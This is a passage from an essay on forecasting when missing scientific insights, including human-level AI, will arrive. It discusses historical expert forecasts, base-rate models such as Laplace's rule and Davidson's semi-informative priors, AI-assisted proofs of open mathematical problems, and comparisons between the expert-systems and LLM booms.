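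Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction but did not know which element could sustain one. He patented the idea, assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, and spent years looking for a suitable element. According to Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb, he wrote to the Admiralty in December 1938 that maintaining the patent no longer seemed necessary. That same month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found evidence that neutrons split uranium. Szilard and Enrico Fermi's team achieved a chain reaction in Chicago four years later.

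Rutherford was right about protons but far too pessimistic about nuclear power. The wording of his remarks comes from newspaper reports, however, and the historian John Jenkin argued in 2011 that Rutherford took the possibility of nuclear power more seriously in private. The story of the street crossing relies on Szilard's memory.

### Wilbur Wright

In 1901 the Wright brothers tested a glider that produced much less lift than they had calculated from published tables and was hard to control in turns. In a 1908 speech in France, Wilbur said he had told Orville after these trials that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew a powered aeroplane in December 1903.

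The brothers knew that wings could carry a person, because others had made many glides. They lacked accurate figures for lift and a reliable way to steer. That autumn they built a small wind tunnel and measured the lift of many wing shapes, and the following year they added a movable rudder. The date Wilbur forecast was about 48 years too late, although hardly anyone knew more about the problem.

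The evidence for Wilbur's forecast is a recollection in a speech seven years later, where it made a good joke. An authorised biography of the brothers says he predicted a wait of a thousand years. He was probably discouraged in 1901, but the number is doubtful.

### Hilbert's three problems

Hilbert's reported ranking of three unsolved problems rests on the memory of Carl Ludwig Siegel, who heard the lecture as a young mathematician. Constance Reid printed the story in her 1970 biography of Hilbert, about fifty years after the lecture. In her version, Hilbert hoped to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis himself, but thought nobody in the room would see a proof that 2 to the power √2 is transcendental. Other accounts give the number as √2 to the power √2. The versions agree that he expected the Riemann hypothesis, which is still open, to be solved first.

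Mathematicians knew exactly what they had to prove in each case but lacked a method. Around 1930, Alexander Gelfond supplied one for the problem Hilbert thought hardest, and other mathematicians soon extended it. Nobody connected Fermat's last theorem to elliptic curves, a different area of mathematics, until the 1980s, and the proof depended on that connection. Hilbert could judge how well existing methods worked on each problem, but he could infer little from that about how soon a new method would appear.

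### Computer Go

A typical position in the board game Go allows about 250 moves, compared with about 35 in chess. Chess programs compare millions of positions by simple rules such as counting pieces, but nobody knew a simple rule for judging a Go position. In 1997, after Deep Blue's victory at chess, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or even longer for a computer to beat people at Go. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the leading professional Lee Sedol in 2016.

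McCarthy was more careful about the date, writing only that AI research would sooner or later overcome what he called the "scandalous" weakness of Go programs. He thought the missing mechanism was the ability to divide a position into parts, analyse each one and consider how they interact. AlphaGo's programmers instead trained neural networks to judge whole positions and suggest moves, and combined them with a search method that other researchers had introduced in 2006. McCarthy was right that somebody would solve the problem, but his description of the missing idea would not have helped anyone recognise the solution.

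Hut's forecast was about 80 years too late. Later forecasters had better evidence because Go lets the weaker player start with extra stones, so they could track how many a program needed to beat a professional. A program called MoGo won with nine extra stones in 2008, and Crazy Stone needed only four in 2013. At that rate of one stone a year, programs would have needed none by 2017. Even so, Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, guessed in 2014 that it would take ten years for a program to beat a top professional without extra stones, though he added that he did not like making predictions.

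### Controlled fusion

Nuclear fusion, which powers the sun, releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. In August 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, president of a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that within two decades scientists would find a way to control the release of this energy. Scientists already knew that fusion worked, since the United States had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and they could calculate how hot and dense the fuel had to be and how long it had to stay together.

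Physicists did not know how to hold the fuel in place. At fusion temperatures it is an electrically charged gas, which escaped from magnetic fields much faster than they had expected. No laboratory got more energy out of fusion fuel than its lasers put in until December 2022, when an American laboratory got 3.15 megajoules from 2.05. The lasers drew roughly 300 megajoules from the grid. Even this limited success came much later than Bhabha had forecast.

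A shortage of money also contributed to fusion's delay. In 1976 American planners estimated when a working fusion plant could be ready under several budgets, and thought the lowest might never produce one. Actual spending later fell below that level. Fusion is therefore a doubtful example of a field that lacked only an idea, and more money in the 1970s might have led to the ideas sooner.

### Why famous cases are weak evidence

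Rutherford, Wright and Hut all overestimated the wait, but these cases do not show that experts usually make this mistake. Suppose experts declare 1,000 inventions out of reach and are right about 990 of them. Writers will keep quoting the ten mistakes, because few people find it interesting that an invention failed to appear, and a reader who knows only those quotations may think experts are always wrong.

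Muehlhauser ran into this problem in 2019 when he looked for evidence on forecasts ten or more years ahead. In Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, he observes that most arguments about whether such forecasting is possible rely on a few anecdotes of success or failure.

He searched for large collections of old forecasts that somebody had checked, but learned little from them. Many were too vague to score. One forecast from 1964 was that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", with no description of what such a machine could do. Forecasters seldom stated how confident they were, so nobody can tell whether someone who was right half the time was careful or overconfident. Often there was no simple method, such as extending a trend, to compare the forecasts with. Most forecasters had little reason to try hard because nobody planned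 to check their answers.

Muehlhauser also commissioned a new study of at least 400 long-range forecasts, but he advises against drawing major conclusions from it. The study treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. One forecast from 1975 described the antennas that deep-space stations would have in 1985. The study marked it 13 years wrong because the stations already had those antennas in 1972, even though the forecast may have been accurate for 1985. Another forecast correctly said that fusion would not be a significant source of energy in 2000, but the study had no sensible way to score a prediction that something would not happen. Collections of famous mistakes leave out forecasts like this one.

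The psychologist Philip Tetlock's long study of political and economic experts avoids many of these faults. Muehlhauser reports that the experts' forecasts captured about 16 per cent of the variation in outcomes one or two years ahead and about 13 per cent over longer periods, mostly three to five years. Muehlhauser had expected a larger decline. But Tetlock asked about elections, defence budgets and economic growth, where forecasters can look at many earlier cases. The results therefore give little evidence about forecasts of an idea that has never appeared before, or forecasts that look twenty years or more ahead.

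### Will there be a warning?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, discussed Wright and the nuclear physicists in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He argued from these cases that a breakthrough often seems decades away a few years before it happens, even to some of the people who bring it about. He therefore expected that no event would make everyone agree human-level AI was close before it arrived.

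Yudkowsky's comparison with a fire alarm comes from a 1968 psychology experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in forms. Three quarters of those who were alone reported the smoke, but only one in ten did when two actors in the room ignored it. Yudkowsky suggests that an alarm mainly makes it socially acceptable to leave, since people may already have noticed the smoke. He thinks AI has no equivalent signal, so people who wait for one will wait too long.

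Yudkowsky also describes asking a panel of prominent AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two gave tentative answers. He took this as a sign that researchers who call human-level AI distant do not have a detailed picture of what will happen before it arrives.

His historical cases, like other famous mistakes, do not show how often breakthroughs arrive without warning. Useful evidence can also appear before people agree. The shrinking handicaps in Go were public for years before AlphaGo, and anyone could have plotted them. Katja Grace of AI Impacts objected in a 2021 essay that people often respond to a danger as evidence builds up, without any single event serving as an alarm.

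Yudkowsky's claim is more convincing about agreement among experts than about the evidence available to them. In 1934, Szilard could explain how a chain reaction would work, and he thought the idea dangerous enough to keep secret. But most physicists saw no reason to prepare for one until Hahn and Strassmann's discovery of nuclear fission nearly five years later, and Fermi was still sceptical for a time after that.

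## What can base rates say about when a missing insight will arrive?

A forecaster who distrusts expert opinion and expects no warning of a breakthrough can still look at how long similar searches have taken. Popper's argument does not rule this out, because the forecaster does not need to describe the missing idea.

A forecaster wants to know the hazard rate, which is the chance that an event happens in the next year, given that it has not happened yet. Nobody knows this rate for a missing insight, so she has to estimate it. She should lower her estimate after each failed attempt, because the failure is a sign that the problem is hard, but it is difficult to decide where the estimate should start and how fast it should fall.

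### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. Laplace assumed that each day has the same unknown chance *p* of a sunrise. Having no other information, he treated every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

The same reasoning works for a search that has failed every year.

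1. If the yearly chance of success is *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.
2. The average of this over all values of *p* is 1/(*n* + 1).
3. By the same calculation, the chance of *n* + 1 failures in a row is 1/(*n* + 2).
4. Dividing the second result by the first gives the chance that one more failure follows *n* failures, which is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The chance of success in the next year is therefore 1/(*n* + 2).

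It is as if the forecaster had seen one success and one failure before the search began. Statisticians call these virtual observations.

At the start of 1985, AI researchers had gone 29 years, from 1956 to 1984, without producing human-level AI. Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1/31 for 1985 alone. The chance of failing in each of the next 20 years is

30/31 × 31/32 × … × 49/50.

Each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves 30/50 as the probability that human-level AI does not arrive by the end of 2004. The rule therefore gives a 40 per cent chance that it arrives by then.

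This is much too high. In 1956, the rule would have given the Dartmouth workshop a 50 per cent chance of success in the first year and a 91 per cent chance within ten years. Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, objects that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. A forecaster who ignores this will still be too optimistic decades later, because her estimate started too high.

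### A lower starting estimate

Davidson keeps Laplace's reasoning but makes the forecaster choose four inputs.

| Input | Meaning | Laplace's rule applied to AI | Davidson's main choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability | The chance of success in the first trial, before any failures | 1/2 | 1/300, within a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 |
| Virtual successes | How firmly the forecaster holds her first estimate (with fewer, failures lower it faster) | 1 | 1 |
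| Start date | When failures begin to count | 1956 | Mostly 1956 |
| Trial | What counts as one attempt | One year | One year, or a fixed percentage increase in research effort or compute |

If the first-trial probability is 1/*X* and there are *v* virtual successes, the chance of success in the next trial after *n* failures is 1/(*X* + *n*/*v*). With one virtual success this is simply 1/(*X* + *n*). The fractions cancel as before, and the chance of success at some point in the next *m* years is

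*m* / (*X* − 1 + *n* + *m*).

Setting *X* to 2 gives Laplace's rule. For any *X*, the formula gives an even chance of success within the first *X* − 1 years. Someone who set the first-year chance at 1/300 in 1956 (*X* = 300) would have thought human-level AI as likely as not within 299 years.

The table applies the formula to a forecaster at the start of 1985 who looks 20 years ahead.

| First-trial probability | Yearly chance after 29 failures | Chance of success from 1985 to 2004 |
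|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/31 | 40% |
| 1/50 | 1/79 | 20% |
| 1/100 | 1/129 | 14% |
| 1/300 | 1/329 | 6% |
| 1/1000 | 1/1029 | 2% |

Human-level AI did not arrive in those twenty years, but that is only weak evidence about which row was best, because even Laplace's rule put the probability of its arrival below one half.

### How much 29 years of failure should count

If the first-trial probability is 1/300, the 29 failures lower the yearly chance of success only from 0.33 per cent (1/300) to 0.30 per cent (1/329). The chance of success within the next 20 years was 6.3 per cent in 1956 and 5.7 per cent in 1985. Three decades of failure don't surprise someone who expects to wait for centuries, so she learns little from them.

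Davidson concludes that past failure is weak evidence against human-level AI arriving soon. Someone in 1985 who gave it a 1 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years could not have justified that estimate by the failures since 1956 alone. She would have needed to believe from the start that the task would take many centuries, or to have evidence about the state of the field.

The conclusion does not hold for people who began as optimists. Suppose someone in 1956 was unsure whether to trust the field's founders or its critics, and gave equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/10 and 1/1000. She would have put the chance of success within 20 years at 35 per cent. The chance of 29 years of failure was 24 per cent if the optimistic figure was right and 97 per cent if the pessimistic one was. By 1985 she should have reduced the weight on the optimistic figure from 50 to 20 per cent, and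 her 20-year forecast would have fallen to 8 per cent.

The number of virtual successes matters for a similar reason. With a tenth of a virtual success instead of one, the 29 failures would cut the yearly chance from 1/300 to 1/590. Davidson thinks such a large drop would make sense only if we had known that AI would turn out to be either very easy or very hard. He prefers values between a half and one, and the choice within that range makes little difference when the first-trial probability is low.

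### The forecast of 2021

Davidson used the method in 2021 to estimate the chance of human-level AI by the end of 2036. He defined this as programs that could do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, and cost no more than a person would. Laplace's rule gave 20 per cent. Yearly trials with a first-trial probability of 1/300 gave 4 per cent. After combining several versions of the model, and including a small chance that human-level AI is impossible, his estimate was 8 per cent, with a range from 1 to 18 per cent. His central estimate for 2100 was 20 per cent.

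He deliberately based these numbers on very little information. He imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956 and heard once a year how many researchers were working on AI, how much compute they used and whether they had succeeded. She would not have heard of AlexNet or any survey of experts, and she would have no opinion about how far the field had come or how much compute the goal required.

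Davidson acknowledged that some people consider such evidence the most important we have. He thought that leaving it out made his figures for the next few years too high, because the systems of 2020 were far from human level. When he assumed that human-level AI would not arrive by 2025, his estimate for 2036 fell from 8 to 4.6 per cent. The rapid progress of the following years is a reason to raise the estimate. He meant the 8 per cent as a starting point for adjustment, so quoting it as a forecast for today would be a mistake.

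### How long mathematical conjectures stay open

A forecaster can also measure a hazard rate from past cases. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes how AI Impacts did this for mathematics. In 2014 the project collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, with the dates they were proposed and resolved, and it updated the list in 2020.

For a conjecture proposed in 1990 and still open in 2020, we know only that the wait for a resolution is longer than 30 years. Leaving out open conjectures would make the typical wait look too short, so AI Impacts used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. For each age, the estimator calculates the share of conjectures known to have reached that age unsolved that mathematicians then resolved. An open conjecture counts only up to its present age.

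The results closely fit an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years. Half of the conjectures are still open after 117 years and a quarter after 234. This is a constant hazard rate of about 0.6 per cent a year, or 1 in 170. The chance that mathematicians resolve a given conjecture within 20 years is

1 − 2^(−20/117) ≈ 11 per cent.

On this curve, a conjecture that has been open for a century is as likely to be solved in the next year as a new one. In Davidson's model, the chance falls with time, because a long wait suggests a hard problem. If we choose *X* to give the same half-life, a quarter of the conjectures are still open after 351 years in his model, compared with 234 years on this curve. Bergal warns that the last hundred years of the curve rest on few data points, so the data may not show which pattern is right.

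The sample has other biases. Wikipedia's editors can list only conjectures that people remember, and people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it. This would make the waits look too short. But a conjecture may also become famous because it is hard, which would make the waits look too long. Nobody knows which bias is larger.

Davidson considers this the best data he has for choosing a first-trial probability, but also the least relevant, because he doubts that proving a conjecture is much like building human-level AI.

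### If AI lacks more than one insight

The 11 per cent figure applies to AI only if the field lacks exactly one insight and that insight is about as hard to find as the proof of a famous conjecture. McCarthy thought AI might need many discoveries, one after another. The next table keeps the hazard rate at 0.6 per cent a year and changes only what is missing.

| What AI lacks | Chance of having it within 20 years |
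|---|---|
| Any one of three insights, each of which would be enough | 30% |
| One insight | 11% |
| Three insights that people can look for at the same time | 0.14% |
| Three insights that people must find in sequence | 0.03% |

The third row is 11 per cent multiplied by itself twice. The chance is lower still in the last row because nobody can begin to look for the second insight until somebody has found the first, so three long searches must fit into 20 years. If *x* is the yearly hazard rate multiplied by the number of years, here 0.118, the chance of completing all three is

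1 − e^(−*x*)(1 + *x* + *x*²/2).

The first and last rows differ by a factor of more than a thousand. To choose between them, a forecaster must know how many insights are missing and whether one depends on another. Nobody knows this, because ideas can't be counted before anyone has had them. Even with hindsight, it is hard to count the ideas AI lacked in 1985. It is unclear whether to include back-propagation, which was already in a thesis, or the transformer, which would have been almost useless on the computers of the time.

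Davidson also tried models with several steps, but the effect was much smaller. His forecaster knows only that at least one step is unfinished, so she allows that it may be the last. He also keeps the chance of success in the first hundred years fixed, because his first-trial probability already reflects the difficulty of the task. Adding steps then lowers the chance of success in the early decades and raises it later. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of human-level AI by 2036 is 4.2 per cent with one step, 5.4 per cent with two and 6.9 per cent with a hundred.

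The 0.03 per cent figure is therefore right only for someone who knows that three insights are still missing, and forecasters in 1985 did not know that.

### Objections to the method

The most serious objection is that a forecaster can choose almost any first-trial probability. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a sympathetic summary, notes that the method depends very heavily on this number. Davidson's best guess for it was 1/300, or about 0.3 per cent. The summary mistakenly gives 4 per cent, which was his result for 2036 with yearly trials.

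Davidson replies by comparing AI with several groups of past cases. He gives most weight to ambitious technologies that an established field was trying to build. He lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years, and thinks they support a first-trial probability between 1/3000 and 1/50. Inventions that transform work and society are so rare that he puts the yearly chance of AI below 1/130. The study of conjectures suggests 1/170. He calls all these arguments fairly weak and says a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more. For the forecaster in 1985, tripling the first-trial probability from 1/300 to 1/100 raises the 20-year chance from 6 to 14 per cent, while cutting it to 1/900 lowers the chance to 2 per cent.

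The choice of past cases can also be biased. A list of successful technologies leaves out failures such as the alchemists' centuries of attempts to turn lead into gold. Reviewers of the report suggested comparing AI with ancient ambitions of this kind, including immortality and teleportation. Davidson lowered his estimate to allow for missing failures, but he couldn't measure how many there were because no catalogue exists of everything people have seriously tried to invent.

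It is also unclear what counts as a trial. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine two seismologists who apply the same rule to the same evidence, a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and finds a 67 per cent chance that the next decade will also have none, while the other treats it as ten yearly trials and finds a 52 per cent chance.

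Sevilla and Erdil solve this problem with a formula that gives consistent results because it does not divide time into trials. After *T* years without a success, the chance of none in the next *t* years is *T*/(*T* + *t*). For AI in 1985 this is 29/49, so the chance of success within 20 years is 41 per cent, which is almost the same as by Laplace's rule and no less optimistic. They warn against using the formula when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the record so far is short.

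Davidson instead fixes the chance of success over a longer period and works out the first-trial probability from that. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 gives AI a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. *X* must then be 181 with yearly trials or 2,161 with monthly trials. By 1985, her forecast for the next 20 years would be 8.7 per cent either way.

### When effort changes

A year in which many thousands of people worked on AI should count for more than a year in the 1950s, when a few dozen did. Davidson therefore tried defining a trial as a 1 per cent increase in the total number of years researchers have spent on AI. He used a percentage because nobody knows even roughly how much work the goal requires. If it might take a thousand times the work done so far, one extra researcher hardly matters, but doubling the total might.

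He assumed that his yearly estimate suited a field growing at 4.3 per cent a year, the average for American research. The number of AI papers had been growing at about 11 per cent a year, so each calendar year contains about 2.5 times as many trials as a year in an ordinary field. The 64 years of failure up to 2020 then count as 160, and the 16 years to 2036 count as 40. The formula gives 40/(299 + 160 + 40), or 8 per cent, twice the result without this adjustment.

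A trial can also be defined as a 1 per cent increase in the compute used for the largest AI system so far. This definition raised the estimate to 15 per cent, partly because Davidson gave half the weight to models in which earlier failures hardly count. His reason was that computers comparable to the brain had only recently become affordable. Moravec's argument about slow computers supports counting trials from that later date. But a forecaster in 1985 who agreed with Moravec should also have given AI almost no chance of success until such computers were available.

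Trials based on compute can pass very quickly. Davidson's central forecast was that spending on the largest training run would rise from about $4.6 million in 2020 to $1 billion in 2036, while compute would become a hundred times cheaper. The largest run would then grow from about 3 × 10²³ operations to 6.5 × 10²⁷. Developers have already reached about 10²⁶, so more than half of the trials he expected by 2036 have taken place.

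In these versions of the model, effort can increase, but each trial still has the same chance of success. That may not hold when people find a new way to search.

### AI and open mathematical problems

Almost everyone who resolved a conjecture did so without help from AI until this began to change in 2025. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes how four mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and improves programs, on 67 problems. It improved slightly on the best known result for 23 and equalled it for 36. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu, a mathematician in Los Angeles, used ChatGPT to answer a question about optimisation that had been open for 42 years. Many of ChatGPT's proofs were wrong, but he kept the correct parts and had a full proof within about a week.

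A hazard rate requires a count of both successes and failures, but the mathematician Terence Tao warned that people were seeing "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". The thousands of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős come closer to providing that count. Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, began listing them on a website in 2023. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, 111 problems on the list changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, although mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier.

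In May 2026 a DeepMind team reported that its system had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, for a few hundred dollars per problem. If AI Impacts' hazard rate applied to these problems, people would solve about two of the 353 in a year. The comparison is rough because many Erdős problems are obscure and may be easier than the famous conjectures on Wikipedia.

Some apparent solutions were not new. At Christmas 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced that a language model had solved Problem 333 on its own. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved it in a 1977 paper. In an earlier DeepMind project, researchers found old solutions to nine supposedly open problems and new solutions to only four.

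In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a well-known 1946 conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. But that summer, The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reported that AI had solved none of the problems in the two hardest categories of Epoch AI's collection of open problems. The article also described the six unsolved Millennium Prize Problems as still out of reach.

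That description was soon out of date. The table shows how far independent people had checked the main results by late November 2026. Several proofs come with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. A person must still confirm that the Lean code states the intended problem.

| Result | Who has checked it | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture (OpenAI, May) | Nine leading mathematicians, who also simplified the argument | Nothing about the disproof itself |
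| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis (Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, with Claude, November) | Two independent groups of Lean experts | People do not yet understand the whole proof |
| Proof that Landau–Siegel zeros, a possible irregularity in the pattern of primes, do not exist (OpenAI, October) | Mathematicians have posted simpler proofs, some with help from AI | Little, if the shorter proofs stand |
| Proof that Yang–Mills theory, used in particle physics, is mathematically sound (OpenAI, October) | Five physicists on a committee that OpenAI convened | OpenAI has not published the 1,147-page written proof, and the second half of the prize problem is open |
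| Solution of the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow (OpenAI, September) | A Cambridge team found that the Lean code does not match the paper | Whether the paper's own argument is correct |
| Proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, and disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis about the speed of algorithms (OpenAI, October) | Experts had only begun to study OpenAI's output in early November | Both are still the company's claims |

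Anders Hansen, who leads the Cambridge team, thinks the Lean code probably contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The Yang–Mills result has weaker support than the Riemann proof because OpenAI chose the committee. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the physicists published the Lean code but do not claim to fully understand the written proof.

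The strongest evidence of a change is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years. It was the last of Hilbert's three problems to be solved, although he had expected it to be the first. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean code on 20 November and that the two groups confirmed the proof the next day. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* adds that Alpöge had worked with Claude for about six weeks and that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician in Waterloo, repeated the checks. The Clay Mathematics Institute still requires publication and a wait of at least two years before it awards the million-dollar prize.

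Hindustan Times counts hundreds of long-standing problems that people have solved with AI since September. At the old hazard rate of 0.6 per cent a year, even 200 solutions in three months would require more than 100,000 open conjectures. Many of the problems were probably less famous than those in AI Impacts' sample, and independent experts have not checked all the solutions. But even if only a tenth of the 200 were comparable and correct, the old rate would require more than 10,000 open conjectures.

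### Why the old rate gave no warning

The half-life of 117 years described how fast people had solved conjectures with the methods they had. A forecaster who applied it at the start of 2026 would have given the Riemann hypothesis a 0.6 per cent chance of being proved that year. That estimate was a fair reading of a record that did not cover language models.

Sometimes the delay came from a shortage of labour as much as of ideas. The Yang–Mills proof builds on a programme that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University began in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told Hindustan Times that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis used many ideas that people had toyed with but had not put together. A problem can therefore seem to need a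 new insight when it mainly needs someone to pursue and combine existing ideas.

Base rates help least just after the method of search has changed. In Davidson's model, a forecaster can respond to a new method by choosing a later start date, which excludes failures under the old one. But she then has few or no failures to learn from, so her forecast depends almost entirely on the first-trial probability she chooses.

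The new rate for mathematics may not carry over to other missing insights. A conjecture has an exact statement, and a computer can check a proposed proof, so an AI system can make thousands of attempts and discard the bad ones. No computer can check an idea for human-level AI in this way.

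## How far does the comparison with today's AI boom hold?

Large language models produced the recent proofs. These are neural networks that developers train to predict text and then train further on problems with checkable answers. Companies spend far more on them than anyone spent on expert systems, and some researchers who remember the 1980s expect a similar ending. Senator compared the two booms shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. He looked at what became of an earlier technique once people understood its limits, and left aside whether language models can reason or will reach the human level.

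Senator regards both technologies as ways of capturing knowledge and finds that each came to dominate research. The conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published one paper with "large language model" or "LLM" in its title in 2022, two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. Both booms also needed special hardware. Senator warns against once again choosing a technology first and then looking for a problem, and he cites a finding by MIT's Project NANDA that 95 per cent of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. The project counted a pilot as a success only if it had a lasting, measurable effect on productivity or profits, so some of those that failed may have worked technically, as many abandoned expert systems had.

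The main difference he grants is scale. Corporate investment in AI exceeded $252 billion in 2024, compared with his estimate of $1 billion for 1985. Adjusted for inflation, that is almost ninety times as much, though the two figures do not cover the same things and the later one includes company takeovers. Today's hardware makers are also among the world's richest companies and sell their hardware very widely, whereas manufacturers built Lisp machines in small numbers, mostly for research laboratories.

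Senator thinks a boom can end in disillusionment, realism or explosion. In disillusionment, the technology fails to meet inflated expectations and funding dries up, as it did for expert systems. In realism, the bubble deflates slowly while people learn where the technology is useful and build it into larger systems. In an explosion, the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet did. Senator hopes for realism and thinks it is by far the most likely outcome, but he does not rule out larger models reaching human-level AI.

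A fall in AI shares would be weak evidence about whether the field was missing a scientific insight. Internet shares crashed in 2000, but the internet still transformed commerce. Expert systems also remained in use after their boom, though with less effect. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that companies renamed the same basic idea "business logic" in the 1990s, and that written rules became central to network security. Attendance at AI conferences, however, kept falling until about 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s.

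| | Expert systems | Large language models |
|---|---|---|
| Source of knowledge | Interviews with specialists, which engineers turned into rules | Very large collections of text and other data, plus practice on problems with checkable answers |
| Generality | One narrow task per system | One model writes, programs, translates and proves theorems |
| Upkeep | Each customer's staff revised the rules; about half of XCON's changed every year | The developer replaces the model for everyone; customers maintain their instructions and connections to it |
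| Hardware | Lisp machines, which ordinary workstations overtook | Graphics processors and similar chips, which large companies make in great numbers |
| Revenue | $105 million for American vendors of tools in 1989 | $30.4 billion a year for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together at the end of 2025 |
| Measured progress | Few shared tests outside chess and speech recognition | Many shared tests, though models soon reach the top of them |

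Unlike an expert-system shell, a language model already contains a great deal of knowledge, so its seller does not face the problem that turned Teknowledge and Carnegie Group into consultancies.

Language models have reliability problems too. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* describes a test in which models answer questions from real spreadsheets and reports. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-6.2 Astra, which the company released on 17 November 2026, answered 62.5 per cent of the questions correctly on all five attempts, so it got more than a third wrong at least once. A MYCIN user could type WHY to see the rule that made the program ask a question, but nobody can trace a language model's mistake to its source by reading the weights.

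Updates can also have side effects, as new rules did in XCON. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), which relies on another news site, reports complaints that the new model interrupted long tasks to ask odd questions and repeated steps in a loop. An OpenAI employee said that some early testers had tried the model before the company made changes in the last few days, and that nobody had repeated the tests afterwards.

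### What the sceptics think is missing

The AAAI surveyed 475 people for its March 2025 report on the future of AI research. About 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce human-level AI. McCarthy's majority view therefore had a large following forty years after the expert-systems boom. But "current approaches" is vague. Developers have since relied much more on training by trial and error, which a respondent could count as the same approach or a new one.

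Yann LeCun, who developed convolutional networks, thinks the missing part is a world model, a component that predicts the results of the system's actions. In a 2022 paper he argued that a teenager can learn to drive in about twenty hours because the teenager already knows how objects move, and can foresee a car leaving the road without having to try it. He has also estimated that a four-year-old, after about 16,000 waking hours, has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes if the eyes deliver two megabytes a second. That is roughly as much as all the text used to train a large model. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that builds world models.

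In 2023 he added a mathematical argument. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Suppose each token has a chance *e* of taking the answer off course for good. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays correct is then

(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If *e* is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens is right 37 per cent of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens is right about once in 22,000 attempts. LeCun's formula assumes that an error spoils the answer for good, which is correct for a system that never corrects itself. But a model that notices a wrong step and goes back can recover from many errors, and models that work through a problem at length often do this.

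Richard Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", surprised some of the essay's admirers by rejecting language models as a route to human-level AI. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that these models learn to predict what a person would say, whereas an animal learns what happens when it acts. In his view, a language model has no goal in the world, so it has no basis for judging whether an action turned out well. He thought that understanding a squirrel would get us most of the way to understanding human intelligence, much as Good had said of a lizard in 1962.

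Developers do now reward models for correct proofs and working programs, which gives the models a kind of goal. But most of this learning stops when the company releases the model, whereas a person keeps learning at work. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the same complaint to Patel in October 2025, saying that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) could not learn continually and were also poor at using computers. He called such problems difficult but solvable, and thought, from his general experience of the field, that fixing them would take about a decade. This sounds more like an estimate of how much work remains than a claim that an idea is missing.

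The psychologist Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks need to be combined with explicit symbols and rules. Judea Pearl wants models of cause and effect that people can inspect and, according to Communications of the ACM, has described current methods as "just fitting a curve to data". Both proposals would bring back something that expert systems had and neural networks lack.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that human-level AI was perhaps five to ten years away and that one or two more breakthroughs might be necessary, though scaling existing systems might be enough. If breakthroughs are needed, his dates imply a very fast rate of discovery. An even chance of finding one insight within seven and a half years, the midpoint of his range, requires a hazard rate of about 9 per cent a year, some fifteen times the rate at which mathematicians used to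 settle famous conjectures. An even chance of finding two in sequence requires a rate of about 22 per cent a year for each. Hassabis could answer that AI has far more researchers and money than any conjecture ever had.

LeCun, Sutton and Marcus agree that language models are inadequate but disagree about what is missing, so an investor who accepted their shared criticism would still not know which laboratory to fund.

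### The case that present methods are enough

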